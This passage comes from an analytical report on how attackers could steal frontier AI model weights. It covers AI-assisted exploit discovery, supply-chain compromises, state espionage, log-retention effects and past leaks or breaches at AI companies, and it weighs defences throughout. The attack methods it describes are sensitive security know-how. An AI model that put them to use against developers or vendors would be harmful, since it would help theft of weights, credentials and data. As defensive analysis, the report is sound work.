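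AI can search a program for errors and help build an exploit, work that used to take scarce specialists a long time. That should reduce the cost of a zero-day and shorten the time users have to safely install a patch, since attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs. Stolen source code may also become more valuable. In a 2025 campaign, Chinese operators took technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, and Charrier and colleagues think the stolen material could help them find new flaws in those companies' products.

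Defenders can use the same tools, and a software maker has the advantage of starting with its own source code. It can look for flaws and repair them before releasing a product to potential attackers. For software already in use, customers still have to install the patch after the flaw is found. If the number of flaws facing the organisation in the earlier example rose by another 50 percent and it still fixed only 39, it would fix 17 percent of them. Verizon advises companies to prepare for an influx of patches.

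Automating fixes may help. Mondoo, which sells tools for managing software flaws, told Computer Weekly that 62 percent of teams still make their fixes manually and only 2 percent have fully automated the work. A frontier AI developer should do better than most, since it has skilled engineers and can check its code with its own models before releasing them. But it still depends on routers, VPN gateways and cloud software made by other companies, and must wait for those companies to patch them.

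### Is the 2025 base rate still a fair guide?

The 2025 figures (31 percent of Verizon's cases and 32 percent of Mandiant's) probably understate how many break-ins will start with a software flaw. They predate the strongest models of 2026 and leave out some attacks on edge devices that nobody detected. Better defences could eventually reverse the trend, but an attacker can use a new exploit the same day, while the median fix takes six weeks.

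The share of break-ins that exploit software flaws is harder to predict than their number. If these break-ins doubled and all others stayed the same, their share would rise from 31 of every 100 to 62 of every 131, or 47 percent. But AI also makes deception easier. If break-ins by every route doubled, the share would stay at 31 percent while the risk doubled.

An AI developer also differs from the average victim, who is often slow to patch. Suppose that 31 of every 100 break-ins exploit software flaws, and that quick patching would have prevented 20 of those. If AI then doubles the remaining 11, flaws account for 22 of 91 break-ins, or 24 percent. If AI triples them, the share is 33 of 102, or 32 percent. Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these cases, so 31 percent could be too high or too low for an AI developer.

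At a company that patches within hours, most of the remaining risk from software flaws comes from zero-days, especially in edge devices, and AI is likely to make zero-days easier to obtain. Patching faster would do little about them. The company would gain more from exposing fewer machines to the internet and ensuring that none of the exposed ones can reach the weights.

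## Reaching the target through suppliers

Every company runs software it did not write, and most keep data on machines they do not own. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches the target through a vendor, service or software component the target relies on. The intruder must first break into the supplier, usually by deceiving someone, reusing a login or exploiting a flaw, and the target's own defences cannot stop that break-in.

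The attacker can tamper with software before the target installs it, steal the access tokens of a service the target has connected to its systems, or copy the target's data from a vendor that holds it. These methods differ in how much of the attack the target could notice.

| Mechanism | What the target can see | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered software | The file, the vendor's digital signature, and what the program does once it runs | That the finished program matches what the vendor's programmers wrote |
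| Stolen tokens | Each request made with the token, if the target keeps and reads the logs | That the vendor stores the token safely and is the one using it |
| A vendor's copy of the data | The contract, any audit reports, and what the vendor chooses to disclose | Who opens the data, who copies it, and whether anyone would notice |

### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. The United States and other governments have officially linked the attack on it to Russia's SVR, SecurityWeek reported. The same service later read Microsoft executives' email. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* sets out what the intruders did:

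1. They were inside the company's network by about January 2019, and spent at least nine months studying its email and software development systems.
2. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into Orion.
3. They planted a program on the build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished product. It added a back door to the versions of Orion released between March and June 2020.
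4. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded those versions.
5. On servers with internet access, the back door could contact the intruders, who pursued only a small share of the customers.

The intruders never changed the stored source code, so a programmer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong. The digital signature didn't help customers either, because a signature shows that a file has not changed since the vendor signed it, and SolarWinds signed Orion after the tampering.

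SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers through the back door, or less than 0.6 percent of the possible downloads. The company had an interest in a low number, and it extrapolated from a sample of internet address lookups. But the White House gave a similar estimate of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to Senate testimony by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (*Strengthening the Nation’s Cybersecurity*, 2021). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because SolarWinds counted only customers hacked through the back door, while Smith thought the intruders might have used up to a dozen ways into their victims, including password spraying and other suppliers. An alert from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, likewise lists the tampered software as only one of the entry points (*Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*).

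The security company FireEye uncovered the campaign after finding a breach of its own network, and told Microsoft in late November 2020. The intruders had first entered SolarWinds at least 22 months earlier. SolarWinds never established how they got in. It ruled out a known, unpatched flaw, and considered a zero-day, password guessing and deception the most likely explanations. A dataset could therefore list many of the customers under "supply chain" even though the first step of the theft, at the supplier, remains unknown.

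Microsoft was one of the customers attacked. The intruders viewed parts of its source code and copied some of it, but could not change any. Smith told the senators that this did not raise "a significant security concern", because Microsoft lets all its employees view source code and plans its security on the assumption that attackers know it. That position is reasonable for a company that can repair its software, though it is weaker now that AI can search stolen code for flaws. It relies on the fact that a well-designed program can stay secure after its code leaks. It does not apply to model weights, because the weights themselves are what the developer wants to keep from attackers.

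SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way. Customers have a simpler defence that does not depend on the vendor, which is to let each server contact only the addresses it needs. The back door was useless on servers without internet access, and limiting connections in this way can block many back doors that a company does not know about.

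### Bybit, 2025

The $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit also began with a supplier's software. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve a transfer, and they used an approval page made by the supplier, Safe.

Attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and used that access to alter the page where Bybit's signers approved transfers. The altered code ran only when Bybit's wallet was in use, so Safe's other customers saw nothing unusual. Bybit's signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

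The Ronin thief had to gain control of five keys, but the Bybit attackers needed none because the honest keyholders signed for them. Better key storage would not have prevented the Bybit theft, even though some statistics apparently count it as "private key compromise".

Requiring several approvals protects an asset only if the approvers can independently check what they are approving. If two employees authorise an export of model weights through the same web page, one alteration to that page could deceive them both. A safer design would show each of them the file, its size and its destination on a separate device that determines these details without relying on the page. The details also have to be understandable, or the approvers will go back to trusting the page.

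### Malicious code packages

Most software includes packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that anyone can download from public collections. One package often requires others, so a company may run code written by hundreds of people it doesn't know. An attacker who takes over one author's account can publish a tampered version of that author's package, and computers that install it will run the attacker's code. That code usually looks for credentials. If it finds any that let the victim publish packages, it can use them to publish tampered versions of those packages too, and so spread by itself.

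A program called Shai-Hulud spread this way in September 2025. It compromised more than 500 packages on npm, the main package collection for JavaScript, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), a blog post citing Verizon's timeline of the year. The number of packages is a poor measure of harm because the number of companies that install a given package may range from none to thousands.

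Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that in 2026 Google linked a criminal group, TeamPCP, to tampering with the code of several widely used tools. They included Trivy and Checkmarx, which scan code for security problems, and LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI services. The group collected cloud keys and access tokens from build systems and later sold the access to ransomware gangs. Security scanners are attractive targets because companies give them broad read access.

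The same group used a tampered code editor extension to compromise the computer of an employee at GitHub, which stores source code for much of the software industry. This access let the group copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal source code repositories.

One defence is to wait a few days before installing any new version, so that someone else has time to discover any tampering. This conflicts with the advice to patch quickly, since a security fix is also a new version. A company can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but it has to inspect those fixes more carefully. Waiting also fails if nobody notices the tampering within those few days. The first altered versions of Orion had been available for about eight months when FireEye raised the alarm.

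### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, most importantly Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Each connection relied on a token that allowed Drift to read the customer's data without anyone logging in. An intruder who had the token could therefore read that data without the customer's passwords or hardware keys.

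From March to June 2025 an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft's September account of the attack did not explain how the intruder first got into the GitHub account.

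The thefts from customers lasted from about 8 to 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the intruder exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. The Google researchers who wrote it think the main purpose was to find credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. The thefts did not rely on a flaw in Salesforce's own software.

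Customers could have seen some of the intruder's activity, because the intruder deleted the export jobs but left the logs intact. Some requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and a chatbot company has little reason to use it. If customers had been able to restrict each token to Drift's known IP addresses, the stolen tokens would probably not have worked from the intruder's own machines.

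Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Google's researchers reported that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Neither the vendor nor its customers could be sure of the damage while the investigation continued.

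Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had publicly confirmed they were affected, about 3 percent of that figure. They included security companies such as Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, so the number of public cases probably depends as much on which companies were willing to speak as on which lost data.

The stolen support records could also enable further thefts, because customers sometimes include passwords, tokens or logs when they ask for help. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, searched its own stolen data and found 104 of its access tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity. An AI developer is unlikely to keep model weights in a sales database, but it may well have credentials there that would help an attacker get closer to them.

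### Mercor, 2026

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026). In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach and linked it to the tampering with LiteLLM, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

Attackers used tampered software to break into Mercor, a vendor that held the AI companies' material. The tampered code presumably collected credentials that opened Mercor's other systems, as it did elsewhere. The thieves reportedly took four terabytes, including database records and source code (Alger, 2026, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*). Material on a leak site apparently included Slack data, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.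 If the four-terabyte figure is right, the stolen data was more than twice the size of Kimi K3's weight file.

How much the AI companies lost is less certain. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says the breach exposed training methods. Two days earlier, Nolan wrote that reports of leaked customer datasets and project details were unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. These reactions show that the companies took the possibility seriously, but they don't show that anyone obtained their methods.

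The harm to individuals is easier to document. Bindley (2026), in the Wall Street Journal, counted at least seven class actions against Mercor within weeks. One lawsuit concerns more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web.

Mercor doesn't need to hold a customer's model weights to do its work, so the more plausible loss is know-how. Instructions to the experts can show what a company wants its next model to learn and how it grades the answers. One break-in can also expose several competitors that use the same vendor.

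An AI company could not have detected the copying by monitoring its own network. It can leave less to steal at each vendor by dividing a project among several or requiring them to delete finished work. It could also have contractors work inside its own systems, where it can monitor them. That would replace some of the supplier risk with insider risk, because it would give thousands of people the company did not hire access to those systems.

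### What Verizon's third-party figure measures

Third parties played a part in 48 percent of breaches, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), up from 30 percent a year earlier. The earlier figure was double the previous year's 15 percent, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

It would be a mistake to conclude that suppliers are the most common route. Verizon's definition covers three kinds of relationship:

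- A vendor supplies software. This includes tampered products such as Orion, but also most cases in which an attacker exploits an ordinary flaw in a product the victim bought.
- A vendor hosts the victim's data. This includes break-ins at the vendor, but also attackers logging in to the victim's own account there with a stolen password, as in an earlier campaign against customers of the data-storage company Snowflake.
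- A vendor has a connection to the victim's network or holds credentials for it. More than a decade ago, intruders reached the American retailer Target over a vendor's connection.

Verizon classes the Salesloft Drift breach as both of the last two kinds, because the intruder stole tokens from one vendor and used them to copy data held by another.

Verizon's third-party figure of 48 percent covers breaches in which another company was involved, however the intruder first got in, so it overlaps with the entry-point figures. If a company fails to patch its VPN gateway and an intruder exploits the flaw, the breach can count under both "software flaws" and "third party". A breach that starts with a stolen password for a cloud account can also count twice. The 48 percent therefore shouldn't be added to the four entry-point shares that Verizon published, which would bring the total to 114 percent.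 The figures also have different bases, because the entry-point chart leaves out breaches caused by errors and misuse.

By a rough calculation, breaches that began with a software flaw could make up more than half of the third-party cases in Verizon's data. Of the 22,625 breaches, about 10,900 involved a third party and about 6,200 began with a software flaw. If all 6,200 count as third-party cases, about 4,700 third-party cases began some other way, or 21 percent of all breaches. If only half count, the figure is about 7,800, or 34 percent. Neither figure measures supply-chain attacks alone, because both include stolen logins to the victim's own cloud accounts.

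The sector figures fit this explanation. Among the six sectors with detailed breakdowns in Verizon's summary, retail has both the highest share of breaches that begin with a software flaw and the highest third-party share (68 percent). Healthcare is lowest on both measures, with a third-party share of 32 percent. The growth in exploited flaws could also explain much of the third-party increase. The share of breaches that began with a flaw rose by 11 percentage points, and if nearly all of those breaches counted as third-party cases, they would account for more than half of the 18-point rise.

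Still, the broad definition is useful for deciding what to ask of suppliers. Verizon found that many of the prominent cloud cases resulted from missing MFA, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. Only 23 percent of third-party organisations had fully fixed their MFA problems. Half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions remained after almost eight months. A customer usually can't fix a vendor's accounts, but it can limit what its own tokens allow and revoke those it no longer uses.

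### What AI companies depend on

AI developers use the same office software and network equipment as other companies, but they also have some suppliers that most companies lack. These suppliers differ greatly in how close they are to the weights.

| Supplier | What an attacker could reach | Closest public case |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source machine-learning libraries | Anything the program using the library can read, possibly including weights | LiteLLM |
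| Cloud hosts | Complete copies of the weights | Snowflake, through customers' stolen logins |
| Chip and data-centre suppliers | The machines on which the weights run | Target, through a vendor's network connection |
| Data-labelling firms | Training data, instructions and project details | Mercor |

Software libraries are a particular risk because a program that runs a model has to load its weights. A tampered library inside that program could read them without the attacker having to steal another password or get around any access rule. The attacker would still have to get a very large file out, so limits on outgoing data are a good defence. Developers can also keep the number of libraries on machines that run the model small and approve each new version separately. Research machines are harder to control, since researchers constantly try new tools and may need the weights to do their work.

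A developer that uses a cloud host depends on the host's staff, software and buildings as well as its own. The three large cloud companies that offer Anthropic's models probably have better security than most AI developers could build alone, but the developer can't inspect everything they do. Encrypting stored weights doesn't fully protect them, because the machine that runs the model has to decrypt them.

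Some recent AI chips can keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, which makes it harder for the host's administrators to read the weights. The developer then relies more on the chip's design and the low-level software that controls it. Few companies make frontier AI chips, so a developer that distrusts one supplier may have no alternative. Contractors who maintain power and cooling equipment are easier to replace, and they rarely need a connection to the computers that hold the weights.

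## How state intelligence services combine routes

State intelligence services mostly use the routes already described, but they can combine several against one target, keep trying for years, and use powers that criminals don't have.

### What a state adds

An intelligence service can wait to exploit an intrusion, whereas a criminal gang has to turn it into money, usually soon. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes an implant (a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network) used by groups with suspected links to China. One copy contained a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. The intruders had installed it after the victim began investigating them, presumably so that it would outlast the investigation.

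States also have reserves of zero-days. Outsiders can't tell how large these reserves are because they can count only the zero-days that attackers have used. China can also learn of flaws through regulation. Since September 2021, it has required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, which may be before customers have a fix.

An intelligence service can make several attempts in parallel. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). The true figure is lower because attempts on the same company aren't independent: detecting one can put its staff on guard against the others. A criminal could also try ten times, but would usually move on to an easier victim.

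Human agents can work alongside hackers. In October 2018 American prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence officers, hackers and insiders over a campaign against aerospace companies. The prosecutors alleged that the officers had recruited two employees at a French manufacturer's office in Suzhou, China. One infected a company computer with malware from an officer. The other, who managed IT security, warned the officers when the company learned of the malware.

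A state also has legal power over firms and people on its own territory. A 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations and citizens to support national intelligence work, so an employee or supplier in China may not be free to refuse. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad.

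### Storm-0558 and Microsoft's signing key, 2023

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, the group broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest public description.

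After a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token and signs it with a secret key. The mail service accepts tokens with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, so it could forge tokens for any user without needing a password or getting past MFA.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed doing so, and the key still worked when the group used it. Microsoft replaced keys of this type by hand, and stopped replacing them entirely in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens made it work for business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

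The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June because it had paid for a premium log of mailbox access and written its own rule to flag unusual entries. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had used stolen credentials or compromised devices, and British investigators, working from a similar theory, spent two days collecting victims' devices. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that the tokens carried its signature but had not come from its identity system. Without that discovery, a dataset might have listed the case as an ordinary use of stolen logins.

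Nobody has publicly established how or when the group took the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key during its creation to a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and was still working on them nine months later. In September 2023, it named a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when the system fails, as the most probable source. It soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

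Microsoft suspects a connection with an earlier intrusion. Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's device at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials and let the compromised device onto its network. In 2021 the group captured a login token, used it to enter the network as the engineer, and looked for information about identity systems.

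Microsoft suspects the group took the key during the 2021 intrusion because it knows of no other intrusion into its network by this group, but it has no direct evidence. The lack of another known intrusion is weak evidence, because the group could have got in at another time without Microsoft noticing. Microsoft also found no sign of a malicious insider and considers one unlikely. If its suspicion is right, the route ran through an acquired company, a compromised device and a stolen token, and anyone classifying the theft in a dataset would have to choose one of them.

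Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora and the RSA theft. That group had long looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who worked on it and the places where companies kept their keys. Its interest in login systems lasted more than a decade, though its methods changed from case to case. When Microsoft disabled the stolen key, Storm-0558 almost immediately began phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

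### F5, 2023 to 2025

F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP edge devices direct and filter network traffic for many large organisations. On 15 October 2025 the company disclosed that a state-backed group had kept long-term access to its systems.

According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the American financial regulator, the intruders reached the systems where its engineers develop BIG-IP and share technical knowledge. They copied parts of the source code, information about flaws that F5 was still working on, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers. F5 found no sign that the intruders had altered its code or build systems, and outside security firms agreed. In F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), its security chief admitted that the company's controls were "uneven".

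Information about unfixed flaws loses value as customers install patches, so a thief has reason to use it quickly. F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August and disclosed it 67 days later, when it also released updates for the serious flaws described in the stolen files. Until then, the thieves may have known of flaws that customers could not patch, though F5 said it was not aware of anyone exploiting them. The Justice Department had decided in September that a delay in disclosure was justified.

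F5 did not explain in its filing how the intruders got in. The most detailed account comes from people F5 had briefed, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). They said the intruders entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against its own advice to customers. F5 declined to comment. In a letter to the company, US Senator Cassidy (2025) also dated the access to 2023, but he cited the same Bloomberg report, so the letter is not independent confirmation.

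The same report attributes the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, but a Chinese official denied this. After getting in, the intruders moved to the systems that ran F5's virtual computers and then did very little for more than a year. One of the people briefed described this as a common way to wait until a victim's logs are deleted. If the 2023 date is right, the intruders were inside for roughly 20 months. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) gives a more cautious figure of at least 12 months.

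It is harder to tell whether the theft led to attacks on customers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre initially saw no indication that the theft had affected any customer's network. Help Net Security later reported that the intruders may have installed BRICKSTORM on some customers' systems.

F5 had also underestimated one of the flaws it published on 15 October, believing that attackers could use it only to disrupt service. In March 2026 it learned that attackers could also use it to run their own commands without logging in, and some were already doing so. The October patch worked, but customers who considered the flaw minor may not have hurried to install it. An intruder with F5's source code could perhaps have understood the flaw sooner than F5 did, though Help Net Security reports no evidence that this happened.

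Attackers were exploiting another BIG-IP flaw, this time a zero-day, in September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Neither F5's nor the US government's record of the flaw identifies the attackers. People also find flaws in edge devices without stolen code, so the timing is poor evidence of a connection.

### How long intrusions last and why the entry point disappears

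Yoder and colleagues report that BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average. Mandiant's medians are 14 days for intrusions overall and 122 days for espionage. A few very long cases can pull up an average, so the BRICKSTORM figure isn't strictly comparable with the medians. It may also be too low, because if the first logs have expired, investigators can only date an intrusion from the oldest surviving trace.

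ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes an espionage campaign in which a group called Velvet Ant kept its access for up to ten years. The group started from internet-facing systems and used them to reach networks that had no direct internet connection.

Investigators generally need logs from the start of an intrusion to trace how the intruder got in. The table estimates the share of intrusions for which those logs would still exist, using the simplifying assumption that an intruder faces the same chance of detection every day. With a median dwell time of *m* days and logs kept for *R* days, that share is 1 − 2^(−*R*/*m*). For BRICKSTORM, the calculation uses the average dwell time of 393 days instead of the median, which gives 1 − *e*^(−*R*/393).

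| How long the victim keeps logs | All intrusions | Espionage | BRICKSTORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| 90 days | 99% | 40% | 20% |
| One year | Over 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Two years | Over 99% | 98% | 84% |

Suppose a dataset contains 90 typical intrusions and ten like BRICKSTORM. With 90 days of logs, investigators could trace the entry in 89 of the typical cases but only two of the BRICKSTORM-like ones. The ten patient intrusions would make up 10 percent of the dataset but about 2 percent of the cases with a known route. Even if all ten had begun with a zero-day in an edge device, a chart of known entry points would include only two of them.

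Yoder and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly. Many intrusions had lasted longer than the victims kept their logs. The remaining evidence pointed to edge devices and remote-access systems, and in at least one case to a zero-day. On several other devices, investigators could see that the intruders had been active early on but could not prove how they had got in. The intruders also used scripts to hide their entry and in several cases removed the implant, so investigators found it only in old backups.

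Even a large company can lose evidence of an intrusion's start this way. Microsoft published 15 May 2023 as the start of the Storm-0558 email thefts. The Board heard that the thefts may have begun earlier, because the date came from logs that Microsoft normally kept for only 30 days.

Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer than 90 days. By the estimate above, keeping them for a full year would triple the share of BRICKSTORM cases with a traceable entry, but the F5 intruders reportedly waited more than a year.

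### Physical access, wiretaps and side channels

Some state methods hardly appear in breach datasets. RAND included a few advanced techniques in its list because several experts testified that states had used them, although there was no public evidence of this. Other state methods are publicly documented, often because a government caught a rival or someone leaked documents.

In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four officers of Russia's military intelligence service near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The officers had travelled there to get within range of the organisation's Wi-Fi network. The Dutch defence ministry later published photographs of the Wi-Fi hacking equipment in their car.

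In 2013 the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and its British counterpart had tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres. The report drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Google sped up its work on encrypting traffic between its data centres. A company that copies model weights between data centres over an unencrypted link would expose the whole file to such a tap.

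A side channel is information that a device gives off unintentionally, such as sound, heat or changes in its power use. Peter Wright, a former officer of Britain's Security Service, wrote in his memoir *Spycatcher* that in 1956 the service used a microphone in the Egyptian embassy in London to hear staff set their cipher machine, which helped British codebreakers work out the settings. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer showed that they could recover a 4,096-bit key within an hour from the sounds of a laptop.

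Such methods are much better suited to stealing keys than weights. At 4,096 bits an hour, copying a 2-terabyte model would take more than 400,000 years. A spy could use such a method to steal the key that decrypts the weights, but would still need another route to the encrypted file.

### Do the public cases represent state operations?

National-security experts told RAND that most top-tier state operations never become public. RAND's interviewees included six government information-security specialists, who may well have seen classified cases. Their testimony deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check it.

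Others argue that states prefer easy, ordinary routes when these work. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, told a security conference in 2016 that persistence and focus would get an attacker into a large network without zero-days, and that other methods were often easier and less risky. He presumably knew of many secret operations, but he also had a reason not to draw attention to his unit's more advanced methods.

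Both could be right, since most state operations could be secret and most of those could still begin with a stolen password. The disagreement matters to a defender only if secret operations start differently from the ones that became public.

One BRICKSTORM case supports Joyce's view. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in September 2025 the security company Volexity found that intruders had compromised a victim's file-storage system, which they sometimes reached through the victim's own VPN. According to Daily Security Review's *VerdantBamboo PLENET Backdoor Sustained 18-Month M365 Intrusion*, they had logged in as a trusted third party. After the victim began removing them, they returned within days through firewall control pages it had left exposed without MFA. The intrusion lasted more than 18 months.

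| Case | How the intruders first got in | Did they need unusual means? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | A malicious link and a browser zero-day | Yes |
| SolarWinds | Never established | Unknown |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | A guessed password on an account without MFA | No |
| Storm-0558's key theft | Never established | Unknown |
| F5 | Reportedly its own software, left vulnerable and exposed | Probably not |
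| Volexity's BRICKSTORM case | Apparently a trusted third party's login | Probably not |

In three of the six cases, the intruders probably got in by ordinary means. This fits Joyce's account, and it makes sense for a state to save a zero-day for a target it can't reach more easily. But the sample is small, and all six operations came to light. If hidden operations rely on rarer methods, traces of those methods would most likely be missing from the two cases where we don't know how the intruders got in.

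Intruders can also follow an ordinary entry with a very skilled operation. In at least two BRICKSTORM cases, according to Yoder and colleagues, they copied virtual computers that held important credentials and extracted files from the copies without turning them on, so the security software inside never ran and could not raise an alarm. In multiple cases, the intruders used valid logins to download source code through the victim's normal web page. In the known cases, much of a state's advantage came after entry, in staying hidden and reaching the asset.

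The public record is probably a fair guide to RAND's OC4 tier, the operations that leading cyber powers run by the hundreds. It is a much poorer guide to OC5, the few operations that matter most to those powers, because these are rare and the attackers can devote far more resources to hiding them.

A state can use a cheap route only if the target leaves one open. A company that closes the ordinary routes should suffer fewer successful intrusions, but a larger share of them will involve zero-days, recruited staff or other expensive methods.

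## What has been taken from AI companies so far

As of December 2026, no leading AI company has publicly confirmed the theft of frontier model weights that it had kept private. The one or two irreversible leaks that RAND counted in 2024 were probably Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu, and both developers had already given copies to outsiders. As far as anyone has shown, Ding's theft from Google, xAI's allegations against Li and the Mercor breach concern know-how, code or training material.

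In the few other recorded cases, outsiders have obtained the weights of models well below the frontier, read staff discussions, used models without permission, and collected models' answers to train competing systems.

### Leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The poster was presumably an approved researcher or someone who had got the files from one. At 2 bytes per parameter, the four sizes of LLaMA total about 235 gigabytes, which takes about five hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. Monitoring Meta's own network would not have stopped the leak, because the leaked copy was already outside it. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

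In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Miqu was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leaked file to its recipient. Like the false exit statements in the insider cases, a watermark helps more with identifying the culprit than with preventing the leak.

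An intruder stole source code and image model weights from NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing and making images, and they began circulating online in October 2022. The company reported a breach of its GitHub account and secondary repositories but did not explain how the intruder got in. NovelAI had adapted its image model from Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the stolen weights gave the thief only the company's improvements.

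Criminals may also have taken weights from Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered a theft of customers' secrets on 6 October. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and the next day they went through the provider to reach those machines.

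The attackers accessed data that included unfinished model weights belonging to a few Fireworks AI customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's security bulletin. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data. Nobody has named the models or shown that copies are circulating. Customers of such services often adapt published models, so these weights were probably not frontier ones. The attackers got in through a supplier of Fireworks AI, which some of these customers may never have heard of.

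### OpenAI's staff forum

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The intruder took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

A forum like this could hold the sort of short, valuable idea that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about, such as which training method worked and which failed. Caps on outgoing data would not stop a thief from reading a few messages.

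OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data. They did not inform the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the theft about fifteen months later, and only because people who knew about it spoke to a newspaper. Other AI companies could have had similar thefts and made the same decision.

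### Using a model without having it

Unauthorised users of a company's service can ask a model questions, but they don't have its weights. The company can shut them out by closing an account or revoking a token, and until then it can record what they ask.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos without permission. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The group reportedly relied in part on access that one member had through work for an Anthropic contractor, which would make this both an insider and a supplier case. Even if the access were closed, a user who had already found a software flaw with the model's help would still know about it.

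Criminals also engage in "LLMjacking", which Greig describes as stealing an organisation's access tokens for AI models and reselling the use of those models while the victim pays. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some victims' bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Fireworks says its breaches were part of this series of attacks.

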